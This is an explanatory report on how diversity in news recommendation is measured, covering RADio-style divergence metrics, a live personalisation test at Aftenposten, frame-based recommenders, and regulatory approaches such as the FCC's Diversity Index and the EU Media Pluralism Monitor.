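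Information about readers is also scarce, but some of Ekstra Bladet's readers had given their gender, so Kruse and colleagues could see that the 32 best entries recommended women 6.3 percentage points less sport than men. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek acknowledge that collecting more of this information would put readers' privacy at risk, particularly for minorities.

Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek argue that European states should help supply the missing data, since Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights makes states the "ultimate guarantor" of media diversity. Current EU rules don't ensure access to this data. The Digital Services Act lets researchers use data to study large platforms' effects, but probably not to build alternatives. The EU is also funding a "media data space" for sharing data, but combining clicks from sites with different layouts could obscure the patterns a model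 needs to learn. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek would therefore like public broadcasters to publish their own datasets. More than one would be needed, because the topics and positions in public debate differ between countries and change over time.

Better data would make diversity easier to study, but would not make researchers optimise for it. The Ekstra Bladet dataset already had the categories needed to reward a varied mix of topics, but the challenge rewarded only AUC.

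### The case for accuracy benchmarks

In 2020, Jannach and Bauer accused recommender systems research as a whole of the "McNamara fallacy", named after the US defence secretary who reputedly relied too much on easily measured quantities during the Vietnam War. They wrote that researchers compete to improve accuracy by a few percent without knowing whether anyone benefits. Some reported gains may exist only because new methods were compared with poorly tuned older ones.

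Offline tests can be repeated by anyone and work for many kinds of recommendation. They are cheap because they need no live site, and they expose no readers to a bad system. Relevance is also compatible with pluralism. An article has to interest people enough to open it before it can inform them, so a varied page that everyone ignores adds little to what they know.

This defence depends on offline scores predicting how people respond to a live system, which they often do poorly. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the Swiss site swissinfo.ch in which Garcin and colleagues found that offline evaluation significantly underestimated their new recommender. It raised the click rate among real readers by up to 35%.

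### A live test at Aftenposten

Holzleitner and colleagues ran a live test at Aftenposten, a Norwegian newspaper that values broad information and public debate as well as engagement. Its editors choose the first four articles on the mobile front page and place another three or four further down. They also decide which articles the software may use to fill the remaining positions, and give each one an initial news value.

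Before the test, the software ranked articles by a weighted average of three scores from 0 to 100: popularity (50%), recency, which includes the editors' news value (25%), and recent click rate (25%). In the test, a personal relevance score made up 20% of the total, and the other weights fell to 40%, 20% and 20%. An article with an old score of 60 and a personal score of 100 would now total 68, so it could overtake one with an old score of 77.5 and a personal score of 20, which would total 66. But no article could overtake one that had led it by more than 25 points under the old formula.

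About 58,000 subscribers took part, half with each version, from 30 November 2023 to 2 January 2024. The researchers set several journalistic indicators beside the usual measures of engagement. They used the Gini index to measure how unevenly views and clicks were spread across sections of the newspaper:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² × mean),

where xᵢ is the number of views or clicks in section i and n is the number of sections. It is zero when every section gets the same number. If four sections get 70, 10, 10 and 10 views, it is 0.45. "Click coverage" is the number of articles that received at least one click divided by the number displayed.

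| Measure | Old ranking | With personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per article displayed | 0.524 | 0.601 |
| Articles displayed per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Clicks per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Gini index, views | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Gini index, clicks | 0.552 | 0.542 |
| Daily click coverage | 0.902 | 0.938 |
| Different articles displayed per day | 142 | 245 |
| Average views per article | 421 | 353 |
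| Share of a reader's clicks on popular articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |

The click rate rose by 14.6%, almost entirely because readers scrolled past fewer articles. They clicked on only about 1% more articles. The share of clicks that readers quickly abandoned stayed the same, so the extra clicks probably didn't come from clickbait. Every journalistic indicator also improved, and Aftenposten later put the personalised version into production.

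Some of those improvements are weaker evidence of diversity than they appear. The researchers use average views per article to measure popularity bias, but this average also falls when people scroll less, and reduced scrolling explains about three-quarters of the drop. The Gini index and the number of different articles are measured across the whole audience, so both would improve if each reader saw a narrower selection that differed from everyone else's, as happened with podcasts on Spotify. Holzleitner and colleagues expect a better-informed readership in the long run, but do not report how many sections or topics each person read.

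The Gini index also does not show which sections gain views. Among articles the software placed, the debate section rose from eighth to sixth in views. Oslo news fell from third to eighth, and politics dropped out of the top ten, while football entered it.

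## Measuring diversity in news recommendations directly

The simplest way to measure diversity directly is to count sources, but a count like the News Quality Initiative's in Des Moines doesn't show how many are enough. Twelve outlets might be too few if one company owns them all, even though four might be enough in a city with four independent newsrooms.

Counting articles by political leaning also doesn't show how the mix affects democracy. AllSides (2025), a company that rates the leaning of news outlets, analysed 166 articles on Apple News and found that 50% came from outlets on the left, 23% from the centre and 2% from the right. The rest came from outlets it had not rated. In a December 2025 analysis of another aggregator, NewsBreak, AllSides treated it as a philosophical question whether a more balanced mix would help or hinder democracy.

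*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) starts with a theory of what media should do for a democracy, then develops metrics for normative diversity, which means diversity judged against that theory. The team combined computer science, communication science and media law.

### Four models of democracy

The theory comes from Natali Helberger, a co-author of the paper, who had described four models of democracy and what each implies for a news recommender. The differences between the models are easiest to see with a hypothetical user who mostly reads about football, in a week when parliament is debating a housing bill.

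In the liberal model, citizens know best what they need. The recommender matches their interests and preferred style, and has to draw their attention to public affairs only at key moments such as elections, so a football fan can otherwise keep reading about football. Most existing recommenders fit this model, although their designers seldom chose it deliberately.

The participatory model expects citizens to take an active part in public life, so everyone should hear about a housing bill, for example, but not necessarily through the same article. A football fan might get a plain explanation and a housing lawyer a detailed analysis. Viewpoints should appear roughly in proportion to their support in society.

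In the deliberative model, people form opinions by comparing arguments. The football fan would see each position on the bill, with equal space and in a calm, impartial tone.

Supporters of the critical model object that calm debate can hide inequality. They want a recommender that gives prominence to people the media usually ignore, such as tenants facing eviction, and they welcome angry or emotional writing.

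Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't rank the models. They want each media company to choose one that suits its mission, or to set its own goals.

### Five metrics

Each metric compares a user's recommendations with something else.

Calibration compares the recommended articles with the user's reading history, by topic or difficulty. Fragmentation compares the news events recommended to different users. Activation measures how emotional the recommended articles are, relative to all the articles available. Representation compares the mix of viewpoints with a target mix. Alternative voices compares the mix of people mentioned with a target mix, based on whether they belong to a minority or marginalised group.

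The table gives the scores that suit each model. A low score means a close match, so a low calibration score means that recommendations resemble what the user has read before.

| Metric | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, topic | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration, complexity | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
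| Representation | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

A reflective mix gives each viewpoint the share it has among the available articles. An equal mix gives every viewpoint the same share, and an inverse mix gives the largest share to the rarest. A dash means the table sets no value, although the text of the 2020 paper also specifies low fragmentation for the critical model.

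The same result can therefore be a success or a failure. Spotify's personalised podcast list made listeners' choices less alike. If a news service found the same pattern, a liberal editor could accept it, but a participatory editor would want to reverse it.

### Computing a score

The 2020 metrics used different scales, and most ignored the order of articles. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) put all five metrics on a common scale from 0 to 1 and gave more weight to articles near the top. A longer paper by Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), RADio*, extended this work.

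The calculation starts by sorting the recommended articles into categories, such as positions on an issue. Each article then gets a weight of one divided by its rank, so the first counts for 1, the second for ½ and the fifth for ⅕. The share of category x is

Q(x) = (sum of 1/rank for articles in x) / (sum of 1/rank for all articles).

A reference distribution, P, holds the shares for comparison, which might come from the pool of available articles or the user's history. The difference between the two is their Jensen-Shannon divergence:

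JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q),

where M is the average of P and Q, and H is entropy, the measure of evenness that the Spotify researchers used. Here the logarithms have base 2, so the result is in bits. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

A feed might have four articles in favour of a new airport runway and one against, chosen from a pool that is evenly split. Without the discount for rank, the feed's distribution Q is 80/20, the pool's distribution P is 50/50, and their average M is 65/35. The entropies of M, P and Q are 0.934, 1 and 0.722, so the divergence is 0.934 − 0.5 − 0.361 = 0.073 bits. RADio* reports the square root, here 0.27, because it satisfies the mathematical rules for a distance.

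With the discount, the score depends on where the article against the runway appears.

| Position of the opposing article | Its share of the total weight | Divergence, bits | Score in RADio* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any (no discount) | 20% | 0.073 | 0.27 |
| First | 43.8% | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Second | 21.9% | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| Fifth | 8.8% | 0.159 | 0.40 |

Moving one article from the bottom to the top reduces the score from 0.40 to 0.05, although the feed contains the same five articles. The drop is reasonable if readers give the first article five times as much attention as the fifth. If they usually scan all five headlines, the discount for lower positions exaggerates the difference between the two orderings.

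*Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (2020) had already proposed a rank-discounted Jensen-Shannon measure for search results whose viewpoints fall on a seven-point scale. RADio's main addition was to apply one formula to several theories of what news should do.

### What a high score can mean

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested the metrics on Microsoft's MIND dataset. They compared four neural recommenders, which predict clicks, with a random selection and a list of the most popular articles. The table shows average scores for the top ten articles.

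| Metric | Neural recommenders | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, topic | 0.57–0.58 | 0.66 |
| Fragmentation | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94 |
| Activation | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Representation | 0.12–0.14 | 0.26 |
| Alternative voices | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The neural recommenders stayed closer to what users had read before, as an editor following the liberal model would want. The random selection had the highest divergence on every metric, including the two that should be high under the critical model, but Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't conclude that a newspaper following that model should recommend articles at random.

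Part of any such score is due to chance. If a service draws five articles at random for each user from an evenly split pool, and the discount is left out, no user can get an even split because five is an odd number. The average score would be about 0.17, even though the audience as a whole sees both sides equally often. The 2020 paper says that representation should be balanced across all recommendations together, not within each list, but it averages the scores of individual lists.

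A divergence also doesn't show whether a feed has more or less of something than the available articles. Suppose 20% of the people mentioned in the available articles belong to minority groups. Without the discount, a feed that doubles their share to 40% scores 0.19 for alternative voices, while a feed that leaves them out scores 0.33. An editor who followed the table and looked for a high score would pick the feed that leaves them out. The 2020 versions of activation and alternative voices did distinguish more from less, but RADio lost that distinction when it put every metric on one scale.

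Small choices in the calculation also affect the scores. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues measured topic calibration for the same recommendations, scores averaged around 0.6 with broad categories such as "sport" and around 0.8 with narrower ones such as "baseball".

Other researchers have also changed the definitions. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) turns off the rank discount and redefines "alternative voices" as a comparison between the angles of recommended articles and those in the user's history. Two systems' scores for alternative voices can therefore measure unrelated things.

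### The pool as a reference

Activation, representation and alternative voices normally use the available articles as their reference, so a biased feed can score well if the pool has the same bias. On MIND, the pool for each visit was the set of articles that MSN had displayed, and how MSN selected them is unexplained. Heitz and colleagues also use displayed articles as the reference in their open-source software. In the runway example, if the newspaper had published equal numbers of articles on each side but its old system displayed four in favour for every one against, an 80/20 feed would get a perfect score of zero.

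The tests on MIND were also limited because the recommenders could only reorder the displayed articles. The full list therefore always matched the pool on these three metrics, and all of the measured divergence came from the discount and from looking only at the top ten.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest comparing recommendations with external references, such as articles by competitors or publicly funded media, or the distribution of parties in government. These have biases of their own. Party shares leave out opinions that no party represents, and competitors may all neglect the same subject. None of the metrics can measure whether a country has enough independent outlets, which regulators assess with separate indices.

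### Equal shares and false balance

The choice of model can reverse a result. The next table gives the divergence in bits, without the discount, for three feeds, assuming that 80% of the available articles favour the runway.

| In favour / against in the feed | Reflective target, 80/20 | Equal target, 50/50 | Inverse target, 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.278 |
| 50/50 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.073 |
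| 20/80 | 0.278 | 0.073 | 0 |

No feed does well on all three measures, and averaging them would hide how the results differ. A company has to choose a target before it can use the score.

Each target is defensible in a dispute over a runway, but on a factual question the equal and inverse targets can create false balance, the impression that a claim has much more support than it does. Suppose that, in a pool of 50 articles about whether a vaccine causes autism, 48 report that it does not and two claim that it does. A reflective feed would give the false claim 4% of its space, an equal feed 50% and an inverse feed 96%.

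The formula does not account for truth. RADio* says that a critical recommender should not promote conspiracy theories or hate speech, but people have to enforce that rule before the calculation starts. They must decide which disagreements are differences of opinion and which are errors, and errors should have no target share.

They must also decide how many opinions to distinguish. If an editor adds a third label, "in favour, with a ban on night flights", a target of equal space for each label gives supporters of the runway two-thirds of the space instead of half. The divergence treats all labels as equally different. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with political parties, where two left-wing parties count as no more alike than a far-left and a far-right one.

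### Labelling articles by their angle

A recommender needs labels for thousands of articles, too many for editors to label by hand. Public datasets don't include viewpoint labels, so the RADio* software finds people's names in articles, looks them up in an online database and notes which are politicians. Mentions of politicians then serve as a proxy for viewpoint, whether the article quotes them, attacks them or has nothing to do with politics. Vrijenhoek and colleagues had no correct labels to check the software's labels against. They found clear patterns for metrics based on simple data, such as topic, but not for metrics that needed more complicated labelling.

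In *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025) label articles by frame, the angle from which an article presents its subject. For example, one article may present immigration as a matter of wages and another as a matter of crime. They use an existing list of 15 frames, including "economic", "morality" and "crime and punishment".

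One news recommender scores each article for similarity to what the user has read, then adds its similarity in frame multiplied by a number, λ. A positive λ favours familiar frames, and a negative one favours unfamiliar ones. The evaluation used click data from Globo, a Brazilian media company, and from Ekstra Bladet, with adapted versions of the RADio* metrics.

| λ | Brazil: AUC | Brazil: frames compared with user's history | Denmark: AUC | Denmark: frames compared with user's history | Denmark: frames compared with all articles |
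|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.668 | 0.785 | 0.563 | 0.655 | 0.711 |
| −0.4 | 0.752 | 0.757 | 0.596 | 0.669 | 0.727 |
| 0 | 0.781 | 0.688 | 0.614 | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.638 | 0.605 | 0.659 | 0.737 |

In Brazil, moving λ from 0 to −1 made the recommended frames less like those in users' histories, as intended, but greatly reduced accuracy. Setting λ to −0.4 produced 71% of the change in frames with about a quarter of the loss in AUC. At λ = −1, Brazilian users' recommendations contained an average of 1.8 frames that were new to them. The Danish figure was only 0.2, probably because Ekstra Bladet's readers had already seen an average of 11.8 of the 15 frames, compared with 3.8 in Brazil.

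The Danish results also show in practice that the divergence scores lack direction. With λ at 1, the system favours frames that users already know, yet both scores are higher than at 0, and divergence from all articles reaches its maximum. A publisher that saw only this maximum could believe it had found the most diverse setting.

The frame labels are doubtful. The classifier was right 67% of the time on American articles and 53% of the time on 300 Portuguese-language ones. It was especially weak on abstract frames such as "morality", "fairness and equality" and "quality of life", which were also among its most common labels. It labelled half of the Danish articles "morality" or "fairness and equality" and only 0.3% of them "political". It labelled 28% of the Brazilian articles "quality of life".

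Even with perfect labels, recommending an article with a different frame may change the subject instead of giving the reader another view of it. Frames were moderately associated with news categories, so a reader who had seen economic articles about immigration might get a crime report about something else. Dattawad and colleagues suggest testing whether a separate term for category could keep the subject fixed while the frame changes.

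### Asking citizens what has public value

Another approach is to ask the public. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO polls thousands of people a day about the public value of programmes they have watched, and uses the answers as a weight in its recommender. At Swedish Radio, journalists label their own stories according to public service goals. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025) describes both schemes and proposes a larger one for Australia.

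They plan to collect every article published on the news site News.com.au in one month and group them by features of their headlines, such as how surprising the wording is. A nationally representative panel will then rate a sample from each group for personal and public interest. A model trained on the ratings will estimate the public value of unrated articles. Unlike NPO's viewers, who rate only what they have chosen to watch, the panel would also rate articles its members might never have opened.

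The 2025 paper describes the method before the survey was run, so it reports no ratings or tests of a recommender. Like YouTube's satisfaction surveys, the method collects ratings for one item at a time, so it cannot measure the mix of items in a feed.

The model may also learn little about civic importance from headlines. One feature is how many people use Wikipedia to look up the names in a headline, and Meese and Herbertson note that this measure tends to favour celebrities and popular culture. They hope to produce several scores for groups with different civic priorities, so that the majority's idea of public value does not override everyone else's. Someone would still have to decide how much each group's score counts.

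### Recommended but not read

All five metrics describe what a system recommends. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) audits a mobile news app and shows how much recommendations can differ from what people read. The data cover January to June 2026 and include 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks.

On days when users had a recommendation list, 11.29% of their clicks went to articles on the list. A comparable list drawn from that day's recommended articles would have included the clicked article 9.13% of the time. Users found most of what they read in other ways, which could include headline sections, category tabs, notifications and search. Even a perfectly diverse recommendation list could therefore leave most of their reading unchanged.

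Users' clicks were also less varied than the app's recommendations. Part of this gap arises because five clicked articles cannot cover as many categories as a list of twenty. Park therefore compared each user's clicks with random samples of the same size from that user's recommendations. Concentration, measured as the sum of squared category shares, was still 0.082 higher for clicks among the 251 users with enough data. That is about the difference between reading four categories equally (0.25) and reading three equally (0.33).

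The logs don't record whether a recommended article appeared on the user's screen, or whether the user finished an article they clicked. A reader who opens articles from fewer categories might still encounter more opinions, but the logs can't be used to check this because they contain no viewpoint labels.

Readers may also reject some of the models. Mattis and colleagues, whom Meese and Herbertson quote, tested recommenders designed around activation and alternative voices. They found limited effects and a "limited appetite" for extreme versions of the critical model.

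### Turning the metrics into targets

So far, researchers have mostly used these metrics to evaluate recommenders. Vrijenhoek and colleagues would like to optimise for them eventually, and others have started to do so. *D-RDW* (2025) presents a recommender that has built-in targets for the mix of articles and scores highest on almost all RADio metrics for the Ekstra Bladet data. Its designers aimed for large divergences because the available articles did not mention parties equally or have an even mix of sentiment. High scores show that the method can make a feed differ from the available articles, but do not show that this made the feed better.

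In a test that aimed for equal shares of each news section, such as sport, crime and opinion, one measure of diversity improved while another got worse. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) ran the test on Ekstra Bladet's data in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*. One of their methods, CaliRec, builds a list article by article, weighing the user's predicted interest against the target. They measured the distance from the target with Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is related to Jensen-Shannon divergence but has no upper limit.

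| Weight on the target | Divergence from equal shares | Share of available articles recommended to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.872 | 88.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.774 | 88.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.481 | 83.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.028 | 77.4% |

At a weight of 0.1, the divergence fell by 43% and coverage did not change. By 0.8, the sections were almost exactly equal, but about 17 of the 155 available articles no longer appeared in anyone's recommendations. A likely reason is that small sections contain few articles, so a system that must fill a fixed share of every list with opinion pieces shows the same ones to many people.

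Kruse and colleagues' own method, NAILS, is gentler. It multiplies an article's predicted click probability by the target share of its section divided by the present share, then rescales the results. If opinion pieces make up 3% of the total and the target is 6%, their probabilities double before rescaling. The version that always picks the highest-scoring articles reduced the divergence only to 3.160 at best. Both methods slightly improved AUC when the target was the mix that editors had already selected, but targeting equal shares generally reduced it.

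Matching a target has one advantage over maximising clicks, which is that it has a natural stopping point. A feed can always get more clicks, but once it reaches a 50/50 target, adding more articles from only one side makes the score worse. Goals that reward high divergence have no such stopping point, as the feed without minority voices shows.

A publisher can still manipulate the labels even when the metric has a natural stopping point. Suppose a feed's budget articles mention government politicians eight times and opposition politicians twice, and the target is an even split. Without the discount, the divergence is 0.073 bits. The publisher then adds one sentence to each of three articles, naming two opposition politicians who "did not respond to a request for comment". The feed now has eight mentions of each side and a divergence of zero, but the opposition's arguments are still missing.

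The alternative voices metric is even easier to game in the form that Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested. Their software classified people as minority voices if it could not link them to a Wikipedia page, a method they call "largely oversimplified". A tabloid could raise its count of minority voices by naming lottery winners and suspects in petty crimes. A well-known campaigner for disabled people's rights who has a Wikipedia page would count as a majority voice.

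## Regulators' attempts to measure media plurality

A regulator that uses a measure of diversity to forbid a merger has to defend it in court against companies with money at stake, whereas a newspaper can replace a poor measure the next month. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasters, relied on a single index in 2003 and lost in court. European authorities use broad sets of indicators and written assessments, which give companies less to challenge but set fewer firm limits.

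### The FCC's Diversity Index

In 2003 the FCC decided to lift its general ban on one company owning a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same area. It still wanted to stop such mergers where they would leave people with too few viewpoints, so it had to identify those places. It started from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which US competition authorities use to assess mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. A market of ten companies with 10% each scores 10 × 10² = 1,000, and one of five companies with 20% each scores 2,000. The authorities treated any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

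To adapt this to news, the FCC needed a share for each owner. It used a survey of where people got local news to give each medium a weight, then divided that weight equally among the medium's outlets:

owner's share = Σ weight of medium × (owner's outlets ÷ all outlets in that medium),

where the sum covers every medium in which the owner has an outlet. The Diversity Index is the sum of the squares of all owners' shares, in percent, so a higher score means less diversity.

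An appendix to the decision, filed with the FCC's *List of Commenters* (2003), works out the index for Altoona, a small market in Pennsylvania.

| Medium | Weight | Outlets | Owners | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast television | 33.8% | 6 | 5 | 254 |
| Radio | 24.9% | 14 | 7 | 114 |
| Daily newspapers | 20.2% | 1 | 1 | 410 |
| Weekly newspapers | 8.6% | 1 | 1 | 73 |
| Internet by cable | 2.3% | 1 | 1 | 5 |
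| Other internet | 10.2% | 1 | 1 | 104 |
| Total | 100% | | | 960 |

Four of the television owners had one station each, so each had a share of 5.63% (33.8/6) and contributed 31.7 points. Peak Media had two stations, so it had twice the share and contributed four times as many points. The Altoona Mirror, the town's only daily newspaper, contributed more than all the television stations combined.

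A merger between owners with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. If two of Altoona's single-station television owners merged, the index would rise by 64 points to 1,024. If the Mirror bought one of those stations instead, the index would rise by about 228 points.

The FCC calculated how much several kinds of merger would increase media concentration, on average, in markets of different sizes. It then banned mergers between different media in markets with three or fewer television stations and allowed them in markets with nine or more. In markets with four to eight, it banned only mergers that combined a newspaper with two television stations.

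### Why the court rejected the weights

Media companies seeking fewer limits and citizens' groups seeking more both sued the FCC. In June 2004, in Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC, a federal appeals court accepted squared market shares as a starting point and agreed that the FCC could restrict ownership to protect viewpoint diversity. But it sent the limits on cross-media mergers back to the agency because it found that the agency had chosen its inputs irrationally and used the results inconsistently.

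The FCC had counted the internet but not cable television, reasoning that cable carried little independent local news. The court thought the same was true of the internet. According to evidence in the case, 62% of internet users got local news from newspapers' websites and 39% visited television stations' sites. Where these sites only republished their owners' reporting, they added no independent viewpoint.

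If the internet were left out, the other weights would have to grow by a seventh to add up to 100%. Altoona's score would then be about 1,111 instead of 960, and the Mirror's purchase of a television station would add 298 points instead of 228.

The court also objected to giving every outlet in a medium an equal share. In New York City, a community college's television station had a share of 1.5%, while the New York Times Company had 1.4% for its daily newspaper and radio station combined. The court wrote that accepting this result would require it "to abandon both logic and reality". The FCC had used data on people's habits to compare television with newspapers, but ignored them when comparing one television station with another.

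The FCC replied that to measure audiences for local news it would first have to decide which programmes were news, which might raise constitutional problems. The court pointed out that the FCC's own survey had avoided that decision by asking people where they got their news.

Finally, the FCC's ownership limits were inconsistent with the index scores. In markets with five television stations, the FCC allowed a company to combine a newspaper, a television station and half the radio stations that one owner could hold, which raised the index by an average of 393 points. It banned combining a newspaper with two television stations, which raised the index by 376. The FCC could choose where to set the limits, but the court required it to explain why it allowed the larger increase and banned the smaller one.

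The FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, overstated the problem when he complained in a press release that the ruling set "near impossible standards" for justifying fixed ownership limits (FCC, 2004). The court had criticised specific choices that the FCC could have made differently. *Why the FCC Avoids Broadcast Diversity Metrics* (Honig, 2004), written three months before the ruling by the head of the Minority Media and Telecommunications Council, made a more basic criticism. It argued that the key issue was how much consumers gain from a little more diversity. Better weights could have made the 64 points in Altoona more accurate, but they would not have shown what residents would lose.

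### Europe's indicators of risk

The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *Media Pluralism Monitor* covers much more than media ownership. Researchers at the European University Institute work with experts in each country to assess about 200 variables, which they combine into 20 indicators of risk. The indicators cover fundamental protection, market plurality, political independence and social inclusiveness, including subjects such as journalists' safety and political control of the media.

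The Monitor also produces an overall risk percentage for each country. A Portuguese news report on the 2026 edition, dnoticias.pt's *Concentração dos media continua a ser principal ameaça ao pluralismo na UE*, gives the EU average as 49%, the same as a year earlier. Hungary had the highest risk, at 75%, and Sweden the lowest, at 26%. A country's overall percentage can hide a large change in a single indicator. If 20 indicators counted equally, a 40-point increase in one would raise the total by only two points.

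However, much less depends on the Monitor's total than on the FCC's index. The European Commission cites the Monitor in its annual report on the rule of law, but no company loses a merger because of a score. The researchers can therefore revise their methods fairly freely. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *MPM 2025 results* says that the 2025 edition replaced three levels of risk with six to make small differences between countries more visible. Companies would have had reason to contest that change if the levels had determined which mergers were legal.

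The 2026 edition of the Media Pluralism Monitor treats online platforms partly as a problem of market concentration. According to a blog post on the results by the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, one indicator measures concentration among the companies that supply information, and another, "Plurality in digital markets", measures concentration among the digital intermediaries that control access to it and make money from it. These are the two most problematic indicators, both at very high risk across the EU. Every member state is at high or very high risk on both, dnoticias.pt reports, partly because large platforms dominate distribution.

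Concentration among platforms does not measure the diversity of their feeds. Facebook could double the number of outlets its users see without changing its market share. A country with five competing platforms could have five feeds that all favour the same few publishers.

### Merger reviews without a formula

EU law also requires regulators to consider pluralism in individual mergers. Under Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, member states must create a procedure for assessing mergers that "could have a significant impact on media pluralism and editorial independence". The article prescribes no index. In 2025 only four countries had rules for a separate assessment of this kind, according to the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom. Sixteen assessed media mergers only on economic grounds, and the rest had special procedures only for audiovisual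 media. Countries that have since passed laws have mostly copied the wording of Article 22 without specifying how to carry out the assessment.

The European Board for Media Services, a body of national regulators, issued its first opinion on a merger in April 2026. It objected to the sale of the publisher Ringier's Hungarian business to Indamedia, a group considered to be affiliated with the government. The Board looked at market share, audience share, people's media habits, who the buyer was and the wider pattern of ownership in Hungary. The Diversity Index could not have taken account of the last two, and would have given the same result for a buyer close to the government as for an independent one with the same outlets.

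The Board decided that a Belgian merger did not meet the threshold for a formal opinion, although it left one group, Rossel, with sole or joint control of all of Belgium's French-language printed dailies. The Board expressed concern about a near-monopoly but considered the case "essentially national in nature". The Belgian competition authority approved the deal with light conditions. Any index of concentration would have shown the problem, so the difficulty was procedural rather than one of measurement. Belgium had no procedure that met the requirements of Article 22.

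### Risk reports under the Digital Services Act

Merger rules have little effect on a feed, because a platform can change which outlets people see without buying any of them. A study for the Council of Europe notes that ranking and recommendation increasingly take place in opaque commercial systems that are less accountable than traditional media. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks to fundamental rights, including media freedom and pluralism, and to have outside auditors examine their safeguards each year.

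For *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) searched this year's reports with an AI research tool built by the news site Tech Policy Press. They compare how 12 services address four recurring topics: the European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI, and scams. A platform could cover all four thoroughly without reporting how many sources or viewpoints its users see.

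TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether these were all the AI-generated videos on the platform, so the figure doesn't show how many TikTok missed. A report on pluralism could have the same defect if it counted the outlets on a platform rather than those a typical user saw.

In its report, X acknowledged that AI features make it cheaper to produce "synthetic intimate imagery", but mostly treated the risk as coming from material made elsewhere. At the time, X was under investigation over whether its own chatbot, Grok, had generated such images. A platform could similarly blame a narrow feed on whom users chose to follow. There is some evidence for this explanation, since people on Facebook in 2020 saw the same ratio of like-minded to cross-cutting posts with and without ranking.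 An auditor would need access to such a comparison to judge how far the explanation was true.

Auditors sometimes reject a company's reasoning. Pornhub refused to check the ages of all its users, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, disagreed and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The Commission had published guidelines on that subject in July 2025, and most companies now compare their own procedures with them. To reach a similar verdict on pluralism, an auditor would need an agreed standard. This is difficult to set because a score on the RADio metrics that suits one model of democracy can be a failure under another.

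By December 2026, the Commission had fined AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, €550 million under the Act over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. In that case and the investigation of Grok, officials could examine individual products or images. A narrow feed may contain nothing objectionable, so officials would have to prove that the mix as a whole was the problem.

### The case against a mandated metric

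Platforms have good grounds to resist a legal minimum for diversity, because it would become a target that they and publishers could game. A minimum for viewpoints would also depend on automatic labels, which are still unreliable. A platform fined because of such labels could make much the same complaint that companies and citizens' groups made about the FCC's weights.

Requiring platforms to publish several measures, with no pass mark, would avoid some of these problems. Regulators could require figures for each user as well as for the whole audience, so that a platform could not report only the more flattering figure. Regulators could also see whether a change to the ranking had narrowed what people saw, but publication alone would not oblige the platform to reverse the change.

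Another objection is that a state-defined measure of pluralism can threaten free expression. To measure viewpoint diversity during a war, for example, a regulator would need a list of positions. If the list included sending more weapons and sending fewer but left out negotiating a ceasefire, a platform would get no credit for showing its users calls for a ceasefire. The platform would then have a reason to replace those posts with ones that counted, so the regulator would have influenced the debate without banning any speech.

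Counting owners carries less of this danger because regulators don't have to classify what anyone says. But the media companies in the Prometheus case still argued that ownership limits restricted their speech and the public's access to information. The court upheld the FCC's power to set limits because broadcast frequencies are scarce and the government could reasonably want them spread among many owners. That argument is hard to apply to a social media feed, which needs no broadcast licence.

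The objection is strongest where pluralism is already weak. In Hungary, no national authority assessed how the Ringier sale affected pluralism. If a government could define the official measure, it might count media groups friendly to it as separate voices because they had different owners.

In *Institutionalising platform dependence*, van Drunen (2026) argues that the European Media Freedom Act may strengthen platforms' power over journalism because it relies on them to carry out the procedures meant to protect news from arbitrary moderation. In van Drunen's view, the EU underestimates platforms' material interests and needs structural measures rather than more procedures.

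### Measuring owners' influence on coverage

The FCC's index used ownership as a proxy for viewpoint, although the agency's own evidence for this was mixed. One of its studies examined ten pairs of a newspaper and a television station with the same owner, and in five pairs the two outlets covered the 2000 presidential campaign with noticeably different slants. *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* (Carragher and Carley, October 2026) proposes measuring owners' influence from what outlets publish. It uses data from 1,364 US news sites between 2018 and 2026 on which events they covered, which sites they linked to and which stories they put on their front pages.

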